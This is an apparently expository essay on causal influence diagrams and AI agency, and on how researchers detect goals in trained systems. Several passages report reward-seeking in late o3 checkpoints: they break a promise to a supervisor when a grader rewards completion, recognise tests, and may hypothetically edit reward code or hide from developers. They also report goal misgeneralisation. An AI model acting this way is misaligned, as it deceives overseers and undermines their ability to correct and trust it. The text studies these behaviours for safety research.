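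The counts alone can't identify the utility node. A coding model may add a command that skips difficult tests out of habit, with no notion of reward. A model whose only goal is a high score may also behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell a goal from a habit, researchers have to change what the model believes the grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

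### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Suppose a coding assistant can build a list in Python with an explicit loop or a compact one-line comprehension.

```
coding style → match with grader's preference → score
coding style → match with user's preference → user's satisfaction
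```

If the assistant's utility node is the score, its style should change whenever it believes the grader's preference has changed, but if the utility node is the user's satisfaction, its style should follow the user's preference.

The obvious experiment is to state the preferences in the prompt, and sometimes this works. A late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. But capable models often treat such prompts as tests. GPT-5.5 recognised a prompt contrasting the grader's and user's preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred, which may show only that it guessed what the testers wanted.

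The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*. In this method, a language model writes invented articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where some claim is true. Further training on these documents leads the model under study to act as if it believed the claim. The researchers used about 4,600 documents per claim, which described only what a grader or some other authority prefers, never how AI models respond, so that the trained model couldn't just imitate an example.

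Implanting one preference at a time did not work. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that serves its users could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. To rule this out, the researchers always gave two authorities opposing preferences. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on the reverse.

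```
grader gap = rate of comprehensions (grader wants them, users want loops)
           − rate of comprehensions (grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)
```

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. They did the same for two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling, and with OpenAI's leadership or the EU law in place of the users.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from the early o3 checkpoints to the late ones. The average gap between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

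The pattern is harmless when it involves quotation marks, but the researchers also found it for honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't complete its task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
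| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint mostly broke its promise when the documents said that only its developers wanted honesty, and mostly kept it when they said that only the grader did. The 87% is close to the rate before any of these documents, so the late checkpoint already behaved like a model that expects a reward for finishing the task. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made it more prominent, regardless of who was said to want it. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar result from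 a second evaluation, in which the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose goals they had set. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it was trained to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had independently trained to hack its rewards. That version's grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, moved much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

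These checks are good evidence that the gap reflects something real about what a model is trying to please, but weaker evidence about why the gap grew in o3. Højmark and colleagues matched the length and variety of the documents for each authority, but they can't exclude some other difference that favours one side. In some environments the models also seldom recalled the implanted facts. A late checkpoint has had far more contact with graders than an early one, so it may have a clearer idea of what "grader" refers to. It could then show a larger gap even if its motives hadn't changed. The comparison between users and leadership wouldn't detect this, since neither is a grader.

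The findings also cover only coding and a few honesty tests, on checkpoints OpenAI never released. A model might follow the grader when it writes code and the user when it chats. The method also can't be used to distinguish a model that values reward for itself from one that seeks reward to avoid modification. That distinction matters for predicting what either model would do if nobody were grading it.

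The effect does not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

### When training favours reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, may help explain why one model would become a reward-seeker and another would not. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure, since *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

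The growth formula for GRPO helps explain why. Under this formula, a behaviour spreads in proportion to how common it is and how much better than average it scores. Suppose a model can solve a task in two ways that score equally well. One is a habit that works only on that task and appears in 10% of attempts. The other is to work out what the grader will check, which works on every task but appears in only 0.1% of attempts. If developers train the model on that task alone, the habit grows 100 times as fast at first.

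Now suppose they spread the same amount of training over 1,000 tasks, each with its own habit. A habit grows only when its own task comes up, but reasoning about the grader grows on all of them, so it grows 10 times as fast as any single habit. The two would grow equally fast with 100 tasks, or with 1,000 if reasoning about the grader had started out ten times rarer. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a fuller toy model, where enough task variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line.

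This is compatible with Turner's account of how reward works. Reward still strengthens whatever computation preceded it, but thinking about the grader can be one of those computations, and it has the advantage of being useful on almost every task. The example assumes that everything the model learns about graders on one task carries over to the next. If less carries over, this advantage shrinks, and reward may strengthen narrow habits more.

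Doing what the user intended is also a strategy that works on every task. When the grader rewards what the user wants, this strategy and reward-seeking earn the same reward, so a variety of tasks favours both over narrow habits but doesn't favour either over the other. When the grader is faulty, only the reward-seeker gets the undeserved points. A developer who wants the agent to learn the intended goal would therefore have to worry about the number of faulty graders as well as the variety of tasks. Making the graders more accurate reduces the pressure towards reward-seeking, but it also leaves fewer tasks on which reward-seeking would be visible.

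Even a model that reliably follows its grader may be pursuing something slightly different from reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that goals close to reward are at least as plausible as reward itself. A model might, for example, want training to preserve its present tendencies, or want its developers to deploy it. In ordinary training, such a model would look much like a reward-seeker. But if it could edit the reward code, a model that wanted a high score on the current task would have a reason to do so, while one that wanted to be deployed might leave the code alone for fear that the developers would notice.

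An analyst who has chosen the right utility node still needs to know what the model thinks leads to it. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. By the end of capability training, some models' reasoning about who might be watching had become so elaborate that the researchers often couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training.

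## Testing whether a diagram describes a real system

*Discovering Agents* gives a general procedure for drawing influence diagrams from the kind of experiment that Højmark and colleagues ran on o3. An analyst changes how each part of a system works, records which behaviour adapts, and uses the results to identify which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. In the earlier examples, the analyst assumed those labels.

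The procedure relies on defining an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

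### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

```
choice → position → cheese
```

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips and the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). The total probability is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for going left. Going left becomes the better choice if the cheese is usually on the left instead, or if the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

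| Chance of reaching the chosen square | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Going right pays | Going left pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A *mechanised causal graph* adds mechanism nodes to this diagram, like those MacDermott and colleagues used for Mr Jones's lawn. The mechanism node for the choice represents the mouse's policy, the one for the position represents the iciness of the floor, and the one for the cheese represents the cheese's distribution. Arrows can also run between mechanism nodes. Here they run from the iciness and the cheese distribution to the policy, because a change to either can make the mouse choose differently.

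To find these arrows, an experimenter has to change the mechanisms in a way the mouse can learn about. *Discovering Agents* suggests putting the mouse in the grid many times. A change to a mechanism then applies to every trial, and the experimenter records the mouse's policy once the mouse has stopped learning. Moving the cheese in a single later trial would be a post-policy change, which the mouse couldn't adapt to.

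The change must also be large enough to alter the mouse's choice. If p is the chance of reaching the chosen square and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Reducing p from 0.75 to 0.6 shrinks this advantage from 0.40 to 0.16, but the mouse still goes right. An experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt to the ice.

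### From adaptation to decisions and utilities

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. The procedure detects this difference by cutting the arrows from a variable to its effects. Suppose the experimenter cuts the arrow from position to cheese by handing out cheese with probability 0.5 wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The cheese has no further effects to cut, so the mouse's response to where the cheese usually is can't depend on any.

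The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy is therefore a *terminal edge*. An arrow between two mechanisms is terminal if the response persists when the variable being changed no longer affects anything else, and disappears when the responding variable no longer affects anything. This arrow meets the second condition because, if someone carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved.

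*Discovering Agents* gives three algorithms:

- The first takes every ordered pair of nodes, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. The mouse's graph has six nodes, counting mechanisms, and so 30 such pairs. The algorithm then cuts arrows to find the terminal edges.
- Another turns the result into an influence diagram. A node is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism and a utility if one runs out of it. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.
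- The last works backwards from an influence diagram to a mechanised graph, so an analyst can see what adaptation the diagram implies.

The mechanised graph can reveal a problem that an ordinary diagram doesn't show. For example, scoring a recommender on predicted clicks doesn't protect users' opinions if the predictor learned from ordinary click records. The mechanised graph shows this as a chain of arrows from the way posts influence people, through the predictor, to the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram looks the same with or without that chain. *Discovering Agents* concludes that a purely graphical analysis of incentives is reliable only if no mechanisms except agents' policies respond to other mechanisms.

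### What the procedure assumes

The proof that the procedure recovers the correct diagram needs five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent chooses optimally in every situation.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one.
4. Terminal edges run only into the mechanisms of decisions.
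5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

*Discovering Agents* treats the first as the most restrictive because it rules out some cases of interest, such as a robot that helps a person and shares that person's utility. The procedure correctly finds how the two adapt but labels them as a single agent.

For a trained network, the assumption of optimal choice is probably the hardest to meet. Each change to a mechanism requires another training run, and training may not find the best policy for the changed environment. Some algorithms wouldn't find it even with unlimited training. For example, Q-learning's policy in the off-switch grid ignores interruptions. Consistent tie-breaking is also unrealistic. Two runs with different random seeds can produce different policies in an unchanged environment, so an experimenter would need many runs to distinguish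 adaptation from chance. The last assumption is easy to meet in a simulated grid but not when one of the variables is a user's opinions.

Finding a decision requires weaker conditions than recovering the whole diagram. The procedure can find one if the graph includes something the agent wants, or a step on the way to it, and if some available change alters the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to. But it may then also mislabel some other nodes as decisions.

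In the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a commenter objects that the real world doesn't come divided into variables and mechanisms, and asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the researchers replies that repeated trials provide a natural division, and adds that the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle. To think them through, the analyst has to state which parts of the system would adapt to changes in which other parts.

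### An actor and its critic

In actor-critic learning, the critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic's score depends on how close its estimate for the chosen action is to the reward that follows.

```
action → state → reward → critic's score
action → estimate for chosen action → critic's score
critic's estimates → estimate for chosen action
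```

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether incentive analysis is reliable, using a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a chance node. Treating the actor this way seems reasonable because it just follows advice. In the diagram, no path runs from the critic's estimates through the state or the reward to the critic's score, so neither the state nor the reward has an instrumental control incentive. The analysis therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, which is clearly wrong.

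Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, and an experimenter swaps the two rewards. With further training, the critic's estimates swap too, and the actor changes its choice. If the experimenter holds the critic fixed, the actor keeps choosing the old action, so it doesn't respond directly to the state's mechanism. It does respond to changes in how its own score depends on the estimates. For example, it would learn to pick the action with the lowest estimate if that scored best.

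The procedure therefore finds two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is its accuracy. The earlier diagram mistakenly left out the actor's decision and utility. The correct diagram doesn't yet give a prediction, because instrumental control incentives are defined only for a single agent, and *Discovering Agents* leaves the extension to multiple agents to future work.

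An analyst can get the expected answer by drawing a less detailed diagram. If the diagram includes only the action, the state and the reward, the action is the decision, the reward is the utility, and the system has an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

The labels thus depend on which variables the analyst includes. *Discovering Agents* gives another example, whose variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the analyst leaves out the readings instead. One of the researchers expects that such changes of detail may change the number of agents, but not whether there is an agent at all.

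### What a frozen policy does with a new option

Levine's thermostat, which kept chilling the room when wired to a cooler, isn't an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. *Discovering Agents* applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes after training. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* also objects to calling trained networks agents, because doing so assumes what researchers should be trying to find out.

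Under this definition, a diagram of the training set-up describes the training process. If an analyst adds a new option to the diagram, they can use it to predict what retraining with that option would produce, but the existing policy may do something else.

Like the lawn controller that ignored its new weather sensor, a mouse with a fixed habit of going right would still score 0.70 if it could see the cheese first. A retrained mouse would walk towards the cheese and score 0.75.

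If the mouse had learned to walk towards visible cheese before its policy froze, it would look much more adaptable, because it would go left when the cheese moved left and still score 0.75. But it would be following the same rule as before, as changing the ice shows. If the ice usually made the mouse slip to the opposite side, a mouse with the frozen policy would still walk towards the cheese and get it only 25% of the time, while a retrained mouse would walk away from the cheese and get it 75% of the time.

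### Keys and chests

A frozen policy may also use new opportunities skilfully, but for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to open chests in a maze. Opening a chest used up one key, and only chests earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. They then tested the network in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the on-screen display of keys it had already collected.

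This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy stays capable in a new environment but pursues a *proxy objective* instead of the intended goal. A proxy objective is a goal that correlated with the intended one during training. The reward here was correct, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this failure from goal misspecification, in which the developers supply an imperfect goal.

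A hypothetical maze shows why the training record didn't reveal the problem. Suppose every key or chest takes ten steps to reach. With two keys and four chests, a policy whose goal is to open chests and one that gathers every key first both pick up two keys, open two chests and finish in 40 steps. With four keys and two chests, the chest-opener still finishes in 40 steps, but the key-gatherer takes 60. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the environment and classifies its levels by whether they distinguish the two goals. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish them, while most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do.

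The training diagram is correct, because opening chests is the utility and keys are only a means to that. If keys stopped opening chests, retraining would teach the network to ignore them, but the existing policy would probably keep gathering keys as if they were its utility. An analyst who used the training diagram to predict what this policy would do with extra keys would get the wrong answer.

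Langosco and colleagues found another example in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end. They had trained the network with an actor-critic method, and the actor and critic had learned different proxies. The critic gave high values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the positions the critic valued most. In the two-agent diagram, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate, but the trained actor did not follow that estimate when the wall was permeable.

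Langosco and colleagues do count such a policy as goal-directed, using a test of whether some goal explains its behaviour better than an arbitrary fixed rule does. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. *Discovering Agents* criticises such tests because they rely only on a system's actual behaviour, so they could classify an accidentally useful rock as an agent. However, actual behaviour may be the better guide for predicting a frozen policy, because the goal that best explains it suggests what the policy will do without retraining, whereas the adaptation test shows what retraining would change.

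### Why the wrong goal survives training

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) offers a causal explanation of the coin result. The coin's position affects the reward, but it never varied during training, so a learner couldn't infer the arrow from position to reward from the data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the network went after it far more reliably.

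This explanation doesn't fully cover the keys, because the network received reward for every chest and none for a key. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it and can pick up shields to protect itself. If it trains only on short episodes, where monsters are always present, it keeps collecting shields after the monsters have gone. The training data included rewards for apples and none for shields, which was enough information to tell the two goals apart. But a policy that pursued shields performed well enough that training put little pressure on it to change. Longer training episodes, which included times without monsters, fixed the problem.

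*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the result. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments. An analyst needs to know which objective the agent will learn, but the proof doesn't show this.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict how an agent's goal will generalise, using its training history. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, in either one or two stages of training. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. Training didn't require the agents to have consistent preferences, but a single score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice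 in about 90% of the pairs that weren't used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

The agents also kept preferences from the first training stage after the second stage trained them to find something else. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. A diagram of only the latest stage would therefore miss part of what shaped the policy. Brown and Young's model, which simulates how a few underlying preferences change during training, predicts the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training history it wasn't fitted to. The mazes are very simple, so this result doesn't show that we can predict the goals of a large language model, but it does show that a proxy objective needn't be arbitrary.

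### Language models that adapt within a conversation

A language model can change its approach during a conversation when it finds that something works differently, even though its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, which makes it look like a frozen policy. MacDermott and colleagues say that adaptation comes in degrees and happens at different speeds. A species adapts to cold by growing thicker fur over many generations, while a person can put on a coat as soon as they notice the cold.

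Whether adapting within a conversation meets the definition depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the rule that maps the whole conversation so far to the next action, it never changes, but if it is how the model handles a task at a given point, it changes with everything earlier in the conversation.

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* supports the more generous reading. It considers a *bandit algorithm*, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which gives the most reward. Its code can stay the same throughout, but how it picks in the second round depends on what happened in the first. *Discovering Agents* treats the way it picks as a policy that adapts to the rewards, and so identifies a decision and a utility. A language model that tries another command after one fails has the same structure, so it can count as an agent with respect to the changes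 it adapts to while remaining a frozen policy with respect to the rest.

Recent experiments suggest that the rest is still substantial. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule linking actions to outcomes. The rule changed partway through without warning. This resembles the mouse experiment because the models had to notice that their actions now had different effects. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and optimal choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62, while the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 8. Keeping the rule constant raised the average by 6 points. Giving the models evidence they would otherwise have had to gather raised it by 9, so part of the difficulty lay in finding out how the world worked in the first place.

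Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers kept each task the same but changed something that a successful solution had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. Four of the seven models they tested had these success rates on one of the three task sets:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
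|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |

Performance on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well a model adapted to changes. GPT-5.4-mini started ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its performance fell about twice as much when the tasks changed. The comparison favours GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once. Models often found evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant. The weaker models tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early.

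When Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions, without saying how to deal with it, the models recovered a substantial fraction of the lost performance. This is much like a pre-policy change, since the model learns about the new conditions before it chooses an approach. A diagram's prediction about a new tool should therefore be more reliable if the model's prompt describes the tool than if the model has to discover it. The prediction can still fail if the diagram has the wrong utility node. For example, a model that finds a way around a read-only folder may only be trying to get a passing grade.

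Developers can also let an agent's weights change while it works. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares 14 ways for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to learn from its own attempts at 109 tasks, either by keeping the experience in its context or by updating its weights. Adding GRPO weight updates improved the average result under every method of managing the context. Such an agent has no frozen policy, and any new tool it receives becomes part of its training.

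## A medical AI whose patients start a second drug

An agent adapts to a change based on what it believes the change will do. An observer who has only watched the agent work has to infer those beliefs from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much the observer can infer.

Their example is an AI that gives patients one of two treatments, 0 or 1. A patient either recovers (utility 1) or doesn't (utility 0). Each patient also has a blood pressure of 0 or 1, which affects their chance of recovery. In training, the AI learns exactly how often each treatment works. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. If the AI knows about the second drug, which treatment will it choose?

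An AI could correctly learn how well both treatments worked in training and still believe that treatment 0 is better for patients on the second drug. Treatment 1 did better in training, where it worked for 60% of patients, compared with 40% for treatment 0. Among patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 worked for everyone and treatment 0 for only half.

### Two world models that fit the same record

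Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, who differ in unrecorded traits such as fitness. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, here called A and B, that agree about everything that happened in training. The table shows whether each treatment works for each type.

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Training: treatment 0 | Training: treatment 1 | A, pressure fixed at 1: treatment 0 | A, pressure fixed at 1: treatment 1 | B, pressure fixed at 1: treatment 0 | B, pressure fixed at 1: treatment 1 |
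|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Types 1 and 4 have a blood pressure of 1 even without the second drug, so the drug changes nothing for them and both models have to match the record. Nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 with a blood pressure of 1, so the models can make different predictions for them. An AI with model A will choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0.

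The safe guess was wrong because it used patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 as a guide to patients whose blood pressure is 1 because of a drug. This is the same mistake as confusing naturally green grass with grass painted green.

The AI's behavior is hard to predict only because the AI adapts. If its policy were fixed and nobody told it about the second drug, it would keep giving treatment 1 to patients with a blood pressure of 1, and an observer could predict this from the record.

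### Grounding and the preference gap

An AI is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects there. If P̂ stands for the AI's beliefs, P for the real probabilities and V for all the variables in the model, then:

```
P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)   for every decision d available in that environment
```

Models A and B both meet this condition in training. Grounding concerns the effects of the AI's own decisions, so it does not determine what would happen if someone else changed a patient's blood pressure.

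Bellot and colleagues assume grounding rather than prove it. They think the assumption may be reasonable for an AI trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question. The observer also needs data on every treatment in every kind of situation, so the AI must have explored before it settled on a preferred treatment. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the AI acts on a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) partly supports this by proving that sufficiently general agents encode a world model in their policies, though it doesn't prove that they use it to plan.

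The *preference gap* is the difference between the utilities that the AI expects from two decisions after the change:

```
Δ(1 over 0) = expected utility of treatment 1, pressure fixed at 1
            − expected utility of treatment 0, pressure fixed at 1
```

It's 0.6 under model A and −0.4 under model B. An AI is *weakly predictable* if at least one decision is worse than some alternative in every world model that fits the record, so that an observer can rule it out. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one decision. The two are equivalent when there are only two treatments. With more options, weak predictability may be enough for safety if the dangerous option is among those ruled out.

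### Why neither treatment can be ruled out

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the change fixes some variables Z at a value z and the AI observes a context c:

```
seen(d)   = share of cases under decision d with context c and Z already at z
unseen(d) = share of cases under decision d with Z at some other value
gain(d)   = seen(d) × average utility in those seen cases

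worst case for d = gain(d) / (seen(d) + unseen(d))
best case for d  = (gain(d) + unseen(d)) / (seen(d) + unseen(d))

The AI is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair d and d*:
worst case for d > best case for d*
```

The unseen share consists of patients nobody has observed in the new condition. The worst case for d counts them all as failures, and the best case for d* counts them all as successes. If d's worst case is still better than d*'s best case, no grounded AI would choose d*.

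With no context to consider, both denominators equal 1. In training, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered if given treatment 1, and 20% had that blood pressure and recovered if given treatment 0. The 60% of patients outside the first group are the unseen patients.

```
lowest Δ(1 over 0) = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4
lowest Δ(0 over 1) = 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8
```

Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. No method of analysing the same data could tighten these limits, because some world models that fit the record reach them. Model B reaches the first. The record still narrows the gap in favour of treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

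The formula also shows how many more patients with a blood pressure of 1 the observer would have needed in training. If they make up at most half of the patients, the unseen patients can always outweigh them, however much the success rates differ. With success rates of 100% and 50%, they would have to make up more than two thirds.

Predictions for a particular kind of patient are harder still. Suppose half of the patients with a blood pressure of 1 are over 60, and the treatments work equally well at any age. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 for the over-60s is then 0.2/0.8 − 0.7/0.8, or about −0.63. It is this low because the theorem allows for the possibility that fixing a patient's blood pressure also changes the context (here, age), so that all the unseen patients end up in the over-60 group. This makes sense if the context is a symptom, but not if it is age, which blood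 pressure can't change.

A causal diagram can exclude such possibilities. If the AI believed that no hidden trait influenced both blood pressure and recovery, it would expect patients on the second drug to respond like those whose blood pressure was already 1. The gap would then be exactly 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the AI would certainly choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a weaker version of this result, which assumes that a third, measured variable accounts for any such hidden influence, and show that this assumption tightens the bounds. But the assumption has to be true of the AI's world model, so an observer who has established it for real patients still has to get the AI to believe it.

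### More environments and vaguer changes

An AI that has trained in several environments is easier to predict. Suppose the second drug comes with a low-salt diet, so the new situation fixes both blood pressure and diet. In the original hospital, only 20% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 and eat a low-salt diet. If treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, the lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.2 − (0.1 + 0.8) = −0.7. Suppose the AI has also trained in a clinic that puts everybody on the diet, where 70% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 and the success rates are the same. The lowest gap there is 0.7 − (0.35 + 0.3) = 0.05, which rules out treatment 0 because it is above zero.

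Theorem 2 extends the bounds to any number of environments that each impose part of the change. The observer can take the worst case for one treatment from one environment and the best case for the other treatment from another, then keep the most informative combination. Extra environments never widen the range. In the limit, according to a theorem that Levine restates, an agent that responds almost optimally to every local change reveals an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. However, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that a model inferred only from behaviour can account for that behaviour and still misdescribe the world.

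A vague description of the change has the opposite effect. Suppose the hospital tells the AI that something has changed patients' blood pressure, but not what or how. The AI might believe that the change has flipped everyone's reading. It would then have seen neither treatment tried in any patient's new condition, so it could believe that one treatment now cures everybody and the other nobody. By Theorem 3, the gap under an unspecified change can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the record contains.

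In practice, the hospital will often know something about the new patients. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the AI from mostly young patients to older ones, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, for reasons nobody has identified. If the AI learns this figure, Theorem 4 gives these limits for patients with a blood pressure of 1:

```
Δ(1 over 0) ≥ 1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2)/0.9 ≈ −0.56
Δ(0 over 1) ≥ 1 − (2 − 0.2 − 0)/0.9   = −1
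```

If the figure were 100%, the limits would return to −0.4 and −0.8. The paper acknowledges that Theorem 4 is looser than it needs to be. In this example, the worst world model that fits the data puts the second gap at about −0.89, which still isn't enough to rule out a treatment.

### What the AI believes about fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if an AI believes its own decisions are unfair. They adapt counterfactual fairness to compare the utility the AI expects for a patient with the utility it would expect if that patient had belonged to another group. If 40% of a group recover, the difference can lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.6. Because the range always includes zero and has a width of 1, the record can never show that the AI thinks its decisions are unfair, or that it thinks they are close to fair. An appendix bounds another measure,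 the direct effect of group membership with a patient's other characteristics held fixed, but that range always includes zero too.

Beliefs about harm are easier to infer. In the paper, a treatment harms a patient if it fails and the alternative would have worked. A theorem bounds the share of patients harmed, but the printed version swaps success and failure for one of the treatments. In the corrected version, the share is at least the alternative's success rate minus the treatment's, and at most the alternative's success rate or the treatment's failure rate, whichever is lower. A grounded AI must therefore believe that giving everyone treatment 0 instead of treatment 1 would harm between 20% and 60% of patients in the original hospital. Applying the theorem to each blood pressure group separately narrows this to between 20% and 40%.

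### Imperfect beliefs and worst cases

No real system is perfectly grounded, so suppose the probability the AI assigns to any event after a given treatment may be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated the new limits by sampling sets of beliefs within that distance of the truth, and got −0.55 and −0.88. These estimates differ from the exact limits of −0.6 and −0.9 because a random sample tends to miss the most extreme case.

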